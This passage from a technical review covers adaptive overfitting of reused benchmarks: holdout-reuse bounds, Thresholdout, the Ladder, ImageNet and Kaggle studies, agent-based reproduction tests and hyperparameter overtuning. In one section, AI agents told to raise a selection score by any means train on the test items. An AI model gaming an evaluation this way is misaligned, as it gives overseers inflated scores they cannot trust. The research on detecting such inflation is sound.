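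Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound this risk in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the feedback from the test data fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of feedback, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a candidate fixed in advance.

The table shows the resulting limits for one candidate chosen after different kinds of feedback on 5,000 yes-or-no items, again with a 5% risk.

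| Feedback | Possible transcripts | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | 2⁵⁰ | 6.2 points |
| 10 exact scores | 5,001¹⁰ | 9.4 points |
| 500 yes-or-no answers | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 18.7 points |
| One answer sheet, marked item by item | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 59 points |

The majority vote uses 500 yes-or-no answers, because the developer only needs to know whether each sheet scored above 50%. It inflates the score by 10 points, about half the maximum that 500 such answers allow. Marking each item is much riskier than reporting only a total score, because one marked sheet reveals every label on a yes-or-no test, and the next submission can then score 100%.

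Restricting the pattern of feedback reduces the number of possible transcripts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) consider a search of up to 50 submissions in which the only feedback is whether each one beat the best so far. The search stops after seven improvements, counting the first submission as one. Only about 14 million different transcripts can end in a seventh improvement, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 items, the paper's limit on the error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, and all seven limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

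The count can greatly overstate the danger, because many transcripts may lead to the same candidate. Suppose a developer reads 500 exact scores but must then choose one of four prompts written beforehand. With only four possible choices, the limit is 2.3 points however many scores the developer saw.

Russo and Zou (2016) replaced the count with *mutual information*, which measures how much the identity of the final candidate reveals about the test data on average. If this is I nats, the expected inflation is at most

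√(I/(2n)).

Choosing from K candidates reveals at most ln K nats of information about the selection set. For candidates that are right half the time, this limits the expected inflation of the winner's score to √(2 ln K) standard errors, which is also the usual approximation for the best of K equally good candidates. The mutual information between the choice and the selection set is much lower if the same candidate would win on almost any set. If one of two candidates wins 99% of the time, the choice reveals at most 0.056 nats, and the expected inflation on 5,000 items is at most 0.24 percentage points.

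A developer usually cannot calculate the mutual information, because it depends on what the search would have done with other test items. It also limits only the average inflation, so a rare large error remains possible. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, *max-information*, based on the largest factor by which seeing the outcome can change the probability of any particular data set. Max-information limits the chance of a misleading result, as a bit count does, and the limits for successive steps can be added together. Developers can then design test procedures, such as Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, that control how much each answer reveals.

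## Reusable holdouts and how they work

A *reusable holdout* is a held-out set that a developer can query only through a program that limits what each answer reveals. Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015. The developer can study a separate training set freely, while the program uses the holdout only to check whether results from the training set hold up. The developer can keep choosing new candidates to test based on earlier answers. The answers stay accurate as long as few candidates *overfit* the training set, meaning that they score much better there than on new data.

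### Why private answers carry over to new data

The method relies on a definition from research on protecting personal data. A randomised procedure A is *ε-differentially private* if replacing any one item in its data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε:

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ O],

where S and S′ are data sets that differ in one item and O is any set of outcomes. (A looser version adds a small constant to the right-hand side.)

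This limits inflation because a candidate's luck comes from the particular items in the holdout. Suppose a search chooses a candidate through a procedure with ε = 0.02. If one holdout item were replaced with a new one before the search started, the search would not use the original item, so the chosen candidate's expected score on it would equal its expected true performance. Putting the item back changes the probability of choosing any given candidate by at most about 2%. The expected score on that item therefore rises by at most about 2% of its value, or about 1.4 points for a candidate that is 70% accurate. The same limit applies to every other item, and so to the expected inflation of the whole score. This argument covers only the average, but Dwork and colleagues proved that differential privacy also makes large errors unlikely.

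A program can make a score private by adding noise, often drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak. Replacing one of n items changes an average score by at most 1/n, so Laplace noise with average size σ gives ε = 1/(σn). For 5,000 items, noise with an average size of one percentage point gives ε = 0.02.

Anything a developer writes using only private answers is as private as those answers, so the guarantee extends to candidates that don't exist yet. However, the ε values of the answers add up. After 100 answers with ε = 0.02, the total is 2, which is too large to give a useful limit on inflation. A refined calculation gives a total that grows only with the square root of the number of answers, which is why noise alone can protect about n² answers. But with a few thousand items, even the refined limit is too weak after 100 answers.

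### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the main procedure in the 2015 paper, largely avoids this problem by revealing a holdout score only when it differs enough from the training score. The user first chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The program then does the following for each candidate:

1. It calculates the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the result with the gap between the two scores.
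3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus noise and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The table traces three queries with a threshold of 4 points and a budget of ten.

| Candidate | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
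| A | 74.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 74.0 | 10 |
| B | 85.0 | 76.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 76.6 | 9 |
| C | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 80.0 | 9 |

For A, the developer learns only that the training score was about right. B had overfitted the training set, so the developer receives a corrected score, which uses up part of the holdout's budget. The program returns a score for C that is 4.2 points above its holdout score, because it tolerates gaps between training and holdout scores that are about as large as the threshold.

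The total privacy loss depends on the budget, not on the number of queries. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as no more than about n² of them involve overfitting.

### The 2015 experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with no pattern to find. Each record had 10,000 variables of random noise and a label decided by a coin toss. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote among up to 500 of these variables.

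With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. The arithmetic is much like that for the majority vote of random guesses. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck, and their holdout correlations are on average about 1.5 standard errors from zero. A vote of 500 such variables is right about 63% of the time on the holdout.

The researchers then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise level of 0.01. A noise variable's correlations in the training and holdout sets rarely differ by more than 0.04, so the program usually returned the training value, and the analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout. The classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and its reported accuracy was correct to within about four points.

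In a second version, 20 of the variables had a weak but real relationship with the label, enough for an ideal classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

These experiments used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires, and meeting its requirements would take far more data. Suppose a developer plans 100 queries, sets a budget of ten and wants all the answers to be within five points of the truth with 95% probability. The formula in the paper gives a holdout size of about 55 million items. Testing each of the 100 candidates on its own fresh items would give the same guarantee with about 166,000 items in total. With that budget, the formula requires less data than fresh items only if there are more than 30,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, but a developer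 who chooses looser ones gives up the formal guarantee.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, can therefore reveal less about the holdout data. It displays a new score only if a submission beats the displayed best by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one point and the displayed best is 71%, a score of 71.8% changes nothing, while a score of 72.3% raises the display to 72%.

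Blum and Hardt define the error as the largest gap, at any time, between the displayed score and the true performance of the best submission so far. For k submissions and n items, a suitable margin keeps this error to the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

with high probability. They also prove that no method can achieve a smaller order than √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all the submissions in advance.

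The error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, k, but the guarantee is still weak for ordinary test sizes. With 1,000 submissions, 5,000 items and a 5% risk, the full formula allows an error of about 20 points, compared with 3.3 points for a list fixed in advance. Achieving this bound requires a margin of about seven points, which is too coarse for most leaderboards. Reducing the error to 3.5 points would take about a million items.

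In tests, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran their coin-toss attack against it, this time combining only the submissions that had raised the score. The final score was no further from the true value than the best score from the same number of random submissions would be. Each new best score makes the next one less likely, so the attacker had few useful submissions to combine.

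They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The contest used 3,600 items for its public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. In the top ten, the Ladder swapped sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and reordered fifth to seventh place on the public leaderboard. None of these changes was statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder preserves a good ranking. It could not test whether the Ladder repairs a bad ranking or how teams would have responded to its less detailed feedback.

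#### Small samples and several criteria

The Ladder can fail badly on small data sets. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, simulated an attacker with 1,000 noise variables and a leaderboard based on about 40 records. The attacker submitted a model for each variable, noted which one caused the last improvement, and then tried it combined with each of the others. After ten rounds, or about 10,000 submissions, the displayed error was around 0.4, although the true error was about 1, no better than always predicting the average. Their remedy, LadderBoot, calculates the score on several random resamples of the records and displays the average. Using fewer resamples reveals less to an attacker but gives honest participants a less precise score.

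The protection also weakens when a leaderboard ranks models by several criteria. With one ranking, a submission reveals information only if it sets a new record, but with many tasks and many ways of weighting them, far more submissions set a record on something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, as it does for accurately answering any k adaptive questions.

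They demonstrated the problem on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their candidates were "routers", which send each question to one of two models. They submitted up to 32,768 random routers, combined the promising ones by majority vote, and checked whether the result ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new record averages. It happened in 95.2% when the leaderboard showed each router's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one.

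Neither leaderboard required a minimum improvement. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, requiring a half-point margin reduced the rates from 56% to 8.4% for record averages and from 93% to 66.8% for task scores. Allouah and Duchi also propose a *Frontier Ladder*, which adds noise and records a submission only if it is clearly the best under some weighting. The rates come from deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

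### Pass-or-fail answers

A developer who only needs to know whether a candidate is good enough can use a simpler procedure. In the *Generic Holdout*, which Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) describe in *The Generic Holdout*, the program answers only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops after k candidates have passed. If the developer tests at most s candidates and each bad one has at most a probability p of passing by luck, the chance of accepting any bad candidate is at most

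sᵏ × p.

This limit comes from counting the possible transcripts, so the required number of items grows only with k log s.

For example, suppose a candidate passes if it scores at least five points above a required accuracy, and a developer tests up to 1,000 candidates. If the developer stops at the first pass, about 2,000 items are enough to keep the risk of accepting a candidate below the required accuracy under 5%. If the developer stops at the third pass, about 4,700 are enough. Thresholdout uses up its budget on candidates that overfit, whereas the Generic Holdout allows a huge number of failures but few successes, so it suits searches in which most candidates are bad. To report the winner's accuracy as well, the developer needs a small additional held-out set.

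Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents similar one-bit answers in their version of the Ladder. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Its procedure, REUSE, reveals only which proposed change it accepted, if any. It accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to allow for every possible history of earlier decisions.

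In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers used the same 2,000 test items every round to decide which change to keep. One rule always accepted the highest-scoring change that beat the current system. Over 30 runs, 75 of the changes it accepted, about 19%, brought no real gain on held-out data. REUSE accepted no such changes. However, final accuracy improved by about seven points under both rules, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm on this data set, the only one the researchers tested.

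### Limits and use in practice

A search that often overfits can use up the budget quickly. Hu and Tang's prompt for bank queries lost almost all of its gain on held-out items. If a search kept producing prompts like that, Thresholdout would deduct from the budget for nearly every candidate, and a budget of ten would cover little more than ten candidates. The developer would then need a new holdout.

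Restricted answers are also less helpful for improving a candidate. A participant who makes a real gain of half a point may see no change on the Ladder, and random noise can put two nearly equal candidates in the wrong order. A prompt optimizer such as GEPA has to read failed attempts, so it needs separate items it can examine freely. Competition organizers have to weigh these drawbacks, because participants use the scores to decide what to try next.

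Many organizers rely on simpler limits. When Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015, Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit and kept part of the test data for the final ranking. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 contest that allowed 20 submissions a week, used 13% of its test data for the leaderboard and kept the rest for the final evaluation. The contest in *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* allowed each team five submissions in total.

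At least one live competition has used a procedure from this line of research. According to *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*, the organizers of a drug-discovery contest used a modified LadderBoot for a round in which teams could submit once a day for 60 days. They allowed only three and two submissions in the other two rounds.

AI evaluations often give more feedback than these procedures would allow. Allouah and Duchi note that leaderboards commonly publish scores for each task, and Sun and colleagues report that self-improving systems typically query fixed benchmarks repeatedly. If the questions and answers are public, developers can calculate exact scores themselves, so no leaderboard procedure can limit what they learn.

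## Why reused benchmarks have held up better than theory allows

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two public benchmarks for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 classes. Most ImageNet papers score their models on the same 50,000 photos. In the worst case, a few thousand submissions, each adjusted in response to earlier scores, could have inflated the scores by many points. Two 2019 studies looked for such inflation and found little. They predate today's language models, but later work on test reuse still builds on them.

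### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Published models were less accurate on the new images than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

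| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Such a drop could come from inflation after years of reuse, harder images in the new set, or bad luck in the new sample. With 10,000 images, luck rarely accounts for more than a percentage point. To separate reuse from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test, so inflation from reuse should make them lose the most accuracy on new images. They tended to lose less than the older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test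 went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test spreads out models that were bunched near 100%. The paper offers a simple model of this effect, in which each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty. If the new images are harder by a constant amount c and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then

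new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c),

where Φ is again the chance that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. With c = 0.45, a score of 98.4% falls to 95.5% and a score of 85.6% falls to 73.0%, which almost exactly matches the CIFAR-10 results. Harder images alone can therefore explain the pattern on CIFAR-10, and the most heavily tuned models show no extra loss. On ImageNet, the value of c that fits is about 0.32 for the weakest models and 0.36 for the top one. The difference is worth about 1.4 points of accuracy for the top model, which could be mild inflation or a small change in how much the images vary.

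The comparison cannot detect inflation that affects every model equally. However, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) points out that accuracy fell by a similar amount for methods that predate ImageNet and that nobody had tuned on it.

Recht and colleagues also showed how sensitive accuracy is to the choice of images. They asked crowd workers to pick out the photos that showed a given class, then built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had picked the photos.

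| Photos in the new test set | Average share of workers who picked each photo | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set's rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photos, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. A difference in difficulty could therefore plausibly explain the drop, but this result doesn't show what the difference was. Workers picked the original photos 71% of the time, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

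### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of rebuilding a test set, because Kaggle usually splits the items at random into a public set for the leaderboard and a private set for the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019).

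In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organizers had not split the items at random. Three others had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items, and the last had recordings from only seven people.

Overfitting should be worst among the leading submissions, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% by public score. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, these submissions scored about a point higher on the public items than on the private ones. A speech recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public items. A coordinated attack with that many submissions could have recovered the labels, but the top submissions scored about a point higher on the private items.

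The study did not rule out mild overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a simple model of chance predicts. They departed most from this model among top submissions and least among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if reuse did some harm. But the model treats similar submissions as independent, and with a large test set even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

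Roelofs and colleagues ignored changes in rank because, when many teams have nearly equal scores, ordinary noise can move a team many places without any overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which uses more recent data, similarly finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel over a competition, though with considerable variance.

### Large tests and similar models

The size of the tests partly explains this. On 50,000 images, the score of a 76% accurate model has a standard error of 0.19 points. If researchers had written 1,000 equally good models in advance, the best score would be inflated by about 0.6 points. The real models differed by tens of points, so the reliability of their scores was close to 100%. But size alone does not explain why adaptive reuse did so little harm, because an attacker with enough submissions can inflate the score on a large test too.

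*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposes that reused benchmarks have held up because models tend to make the same mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Independent mistakes would have given 62%. For models with 76% accuracy, 85% agreement implies an error correlation of about 0.6. By the earlier rule for shared luck, the inflation from picking the best of several equally good models is then about a third smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

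The paper measures the benefit differently, as the number of models researchers can test on 50,000 images while staying 95% sure that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and accounting for similarity between models allows about four times as many. This gain is smaller than it seems because the error limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so for the same 257,000 models the limit would shrink by only about 4%. If the models' errors were independent on all but a set of easy images, researchers could test about 100 million models, but real models also share mistakes on hard images.

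Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues found 97.5% agreement among 20 randomly chosen network designs from an adaptive search on CIFAR-10. Because the designs were 96.8% accurate, they would have agreed about 94% of the time even if their mistakes had been independent. The correlation between their errors is again about 0.6.

Similarity therefore reduces ordinary selection bias but does not remove it. The researchers also left open whether models are as similar outside image classification.

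### Many possible answers

ImageNet's 1,000 classes make an attack harder, because a wrong guess reveals little about which of the other 999 labels is right. Feldman and colleagues tried to inflate an ImageNet score. Their best attack started from the predictions of a good model and considered only its two most likely classes for each image. After 5,000 submissions, the score was about 3 points too high. The majority vote described earlier adds about 10 points with the same number of submissions on 50,000 coin-toss labels.

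Extra classes limit the damage a determined attacker can do, and a researcher who is not trying to cheat would probably do less. But extra classes cannot be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues found the same general pattern in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for problems with only two classes.

### How researchers search

The worst-case proofs assume an analyst who uses every past score as effectively as possible to produce a misleading result. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies more realistic analysts, whose knowledge changes with each new result according to fixed but unknown rules. If old results gradually lose their influence, or if the analyst never moves far from an initial belief, the possible error is larger than for a fixed list but smaller than in the worst case. The theory also covers some uses of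 gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a model in many small steps using the same data.

Arora and Zhang find this plausible but think nobody can test it. They add that it gives researchers no way to notice when reuse has gone too far. Recht and colleagues mention the related possibility that researchers respond mainly to new records, so the field behaves rather like Blum and Hardt's Ladder.

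### Strategies with short descriptions

Researchers can check Arora and Zhang's explanation for a particular model. If they can write a k-bit description of how to build the model, without using anything learned from the test set, the counting argument used earlier for transcripts limits the error to about a constant times √(k/n).

The length of a description depends on who reads it. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field until the test set was created and, like Rip van Winkle, has been asleep since. Momentum is an old technique, so this referee understands "train with momentum 0.9". But the researcher has to spell out batch normalization, which is newer than ImageNet and may have become popular because it raised ImageNet scores. A network's millions of learned parameters don't count towards the length, because the referee trains a new copy from random starting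 values.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an influential 152-layer network. They counted between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether they treated the methods of AlexNet, an earlier network, as already known. On ImageNet, the right class is missing from ResNet-152's five best guesses for 4.5% of images. The bound puts the true error rate at no more than 7.4% to 9.5%, with 95% confidence. So reuse cannot have made the score meaningless, but it could have made the measured error rate too low by as much as three to five points.

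### Testing the idea with AI agents

Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can be restarted with no memory of the scores it has seen. In 2026, Bertran and colleagues used such restarts to test whether successful strategies have short descriptions. They ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus model on eight data sets, with tasks ranging from predicting people's income to training a small language model.

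1. An *explorer* agent repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and sees its score on the selection set. It does this for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A *compressor* agent reads the record of the search and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh *reproducer* agent receives only this note and the training data. It cannot see the selection set or the explorer's code.

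If the explorer's gains came from luck with particular test items, the reproducer should lose them. The researchers checked 41 checkpoints where the explorer had set a new best score. With either length of note, the reproducer beat or came within 5% of the explorer's score at 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the note left out necessary details. With an empty note, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes carried useful information. One language-model strategy with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance dropped sharply at eight.

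The 5% margin is wide enough that this check would not detect an inflation of a few points. If the explorer's model scored 94%, the reproducer's could score 89.3% and still pass. The formal guarantee for a 32-token note is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, it limits the error only to about 20 points, and it applies to the reproducer's model rather than the explorer's. The explorers' scores on held-out items are more direct evidence, and they stayed close to the selection scores on all eight data sets.

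#### One bit of feedback

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight data sets, the models it produced did as well on held-out data as those from explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the explorers were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

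Counting the possible transcripts, as before, also gives a guaranteed limit on the error for the explorer's own models. Suppose the benchmark has 5,000 items and the explorer is restricted in advance to 50 submissions and seven improvements. The limit then rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

A more precise calculation gives tighter limits for very accurate models. For a CIFAR-10 model that scored 94%, the true accuracy could be at most 2.5 points lower. On the five classification data sets, the observed differences between selection and held-out scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

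#### Forcing the agents to overfit

The researchers then checked whether short notes would expose real overfitting. They told explorers to maximize the selection score by any means and let them open the selection items, including the labels. For some data sets they also added wrong labels or used a much smaller selection set, such as 200 CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000.

The agents soon trained their models on the selection items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the selection score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token notes fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38. They also did so at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, and those 6 were false alarms. The method therefore detects blatant cheating well, but the experiment did not test it on the subtler inflation that comes from ordinary selection.

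### Rankings can outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-designed the Ladder and co-wrote several of these studies, draws a broader conclusion from them, describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning" (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the case against benchmarks, including that competition encourages gaming and that test scores can give a false picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with humans.

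Hardt answers that the ranking of models is more useful than their scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on the book, accuracies do not carry over even between similar data sets, but rankings carry over surprisingly well. Its most striking example is ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

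A stable ranking is enough to keep regret low for a developer choosing between candidates, even if every score is ten points too high. It is not enough to show that a model is 83% accurate, or that it is more accurate than a human, whose score may not fall with the model's on a new test. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, average human accuracy was not significantly different on the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models.

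Rankings are also less stable among models with similar scores. The models that ranked first and fourth on the original ImageNet test were 0.4 points apart, and on the new images the fourth scored higher.

### Where the reassurance stops

Most of the outliers on Kaggle had few test items. On 90 items, the score of a 70% accurate model has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so picking the top scorer strongly favors lucky models even without adaptive reuse. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, though they say a firm recommendation needs more evidence. Developers who tune prompts often use far fewer, and Hu and Tang's searches with 16 items produced greatly inflated scores.

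**Access to the test items.** Kaggle participants never saw the test labels, and the explorers in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments saw only scores or yes-or-no answers. When agents could open the test items and were told to raise the score at any cost, they trained on those items. The favourable results therefore do not apply to a search program that can read the answers.

The guarantees assume that the agent learns about the test items only through the feedback or the note. That assumption fails if the agent is a language model that saw the items during its own training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, and they argue that an agent with memorized answers would not have needed a long search. They acknowledge that test data newer than the model would be a better check for memorization.

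A related problem is that Claude, unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee, has learned which techniques became popular after ImageNet and CIFAR-10 appeared. A short note can rely on that knowledge, some of which researchers gained by using those same benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' own searches added little inflation, but it doesn't rule out inflation from earlier research. The synthetic gene data set avoids this problem because nobody had published results on it, and there the reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints.

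An automated search could make a million submissions. The largest Kaggle competition in the accuracy group had about 35,000, spread over many teams. Bertran and colleagues' explorers ran for several hundred rounds at most, and the guarantee covers only 50 submissions. With a million submissions, 5,000 test items and still only seven improvements, the one-bit limit would rise from 4.7 points to 9. A search that long would probably find more improvements. With 20, the limit would be 15 points, and bringing it back to 4.7 would take about 52,000 test items.

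## Tuning and self-improvement loops that keep what scores better

Developers who tune a model, or let it revise its own instructions, often have a few hundred test items or fewer, compared with ImageNet's 50,000. They also repeatedly try a change, score it on the selection set and keep it if the score rises.

### Tuning for too long

Most learning algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Tuning means trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best on data left out of training. When data are scarce, developers usually calculate this score by cross-validation. For example, they might split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. The score is the average of the five results.

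Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning a classifier for too long can make it worse. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 records each. On each one, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validation error. Because the data were artificial, they could also calculate the true error. On average, both errors fell at first. After about 30 to 40 steps, the true error began to rise slowly while the cross-validation error kept falling, because the later steps were fitting the settings to quirks of each set's 64 records.

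Cawley and Talbot argue that a score used for choosing settings needs low variance at least as much as low bias, because an error that is the same for every setting doesn't change the ranking. They also found that the performance lost by choosing with a high-variance score was often as large as the difference between two learning algorithms. A study comparing algorithms may therefore be measuring how well the researchers tuned each one.

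### Nested cross-validation

The winning setting's cross-validation score is inflated, like any other winner's score. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which researchers tuned models on data with no pattern to find. The winning settings still appeared to predict much better than chance.

*Nested cross-validation* avoids this by treating tuning as a part of training.

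1. The developer splits the data into five outer parts and sets one aside.
2. The developer runs the whole tuning procedure on the other four parts, including its own inner cross-validation, and picks a setting.
3. The developer trains a model with that setting on the four parts and scores it on the part set aside.
4. The developer repeats this for each outer part and averages the five scores.

Each model is scored on items that were not used to choose its settings, so selection does not inflate the average score. The developer then tunes once more on all the data to get a model to deploy.

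The main drawback is the extra computation. Trying 100 settings with five-part cross-validation takes 500 training runs, and nesting that search inside five outer rounds takes another 2,505. As with cross-fitting, the result describes the whole procedure rather than the deployed model. It tends to be slightly pessimistic because each outer round's model is trained on only 80% of the data.

Nesting also requires a procedure that the developer can repeat. Sauer and colleagues point out that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods for filling in missing values, and keep whichever works best. This is tuning too, but they may not recognise it as such or report it, and they could hardly repeat it the same way five times. A held-out set is simpler when there is enough data.

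### How often tuning makes a model worse

A setting with an inflated score can still be a good choice. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) therefore measured how often a search replaces a good setting with a worse one that happened to score higher. The *incumbent* is the setting with the best selection score so far. *Overtuning* is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far.

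For example, a search might start with a setting whose true error is 20%, switch to one at 15% and end with one at 16%. The overtuning is one point. The search lost one of the five points it had gained, so the *relative overtuning* is 0.2. If the search had ended at 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2. Any value above 1 means the starting setting was better than the final one. Overtuning is never larger than regret, because regret also counts good settings that were never the incumbent.

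Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both selection scores and separate test scores. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and another 10% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of runs, the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried.

These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the test score never improved by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. In some of those runs, the starting setting may have been better than everything that replaced it, so the share of all runs that ended worse could be higher or lower than 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% ended worse than they started.

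One collection varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 runs that each tried 500 settings. In the researchers' statistical model, repeated cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single split into training and selection data. Using 5,000 records instead of 500 lowered the odds by about 47%. CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, had five times the odds of overtuning that a simple linear method had. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, but this effect levelled off.

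One remedy is to draw a new random split for each setting instead of using one split for the whole search. In runs that scored each setting on a single split and measured performance by AUC, this raised inflation by 5.5 points but lowered regret by 0.6 points. The extra inflation would be expected when candidates' scores no longer share the same chance error. The choices probably improved because the search no longer depended on one possibly misleading split. Across all conditions, however, new splits slightly increased overtuning.

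### How a self-improvement loop overstates its gains

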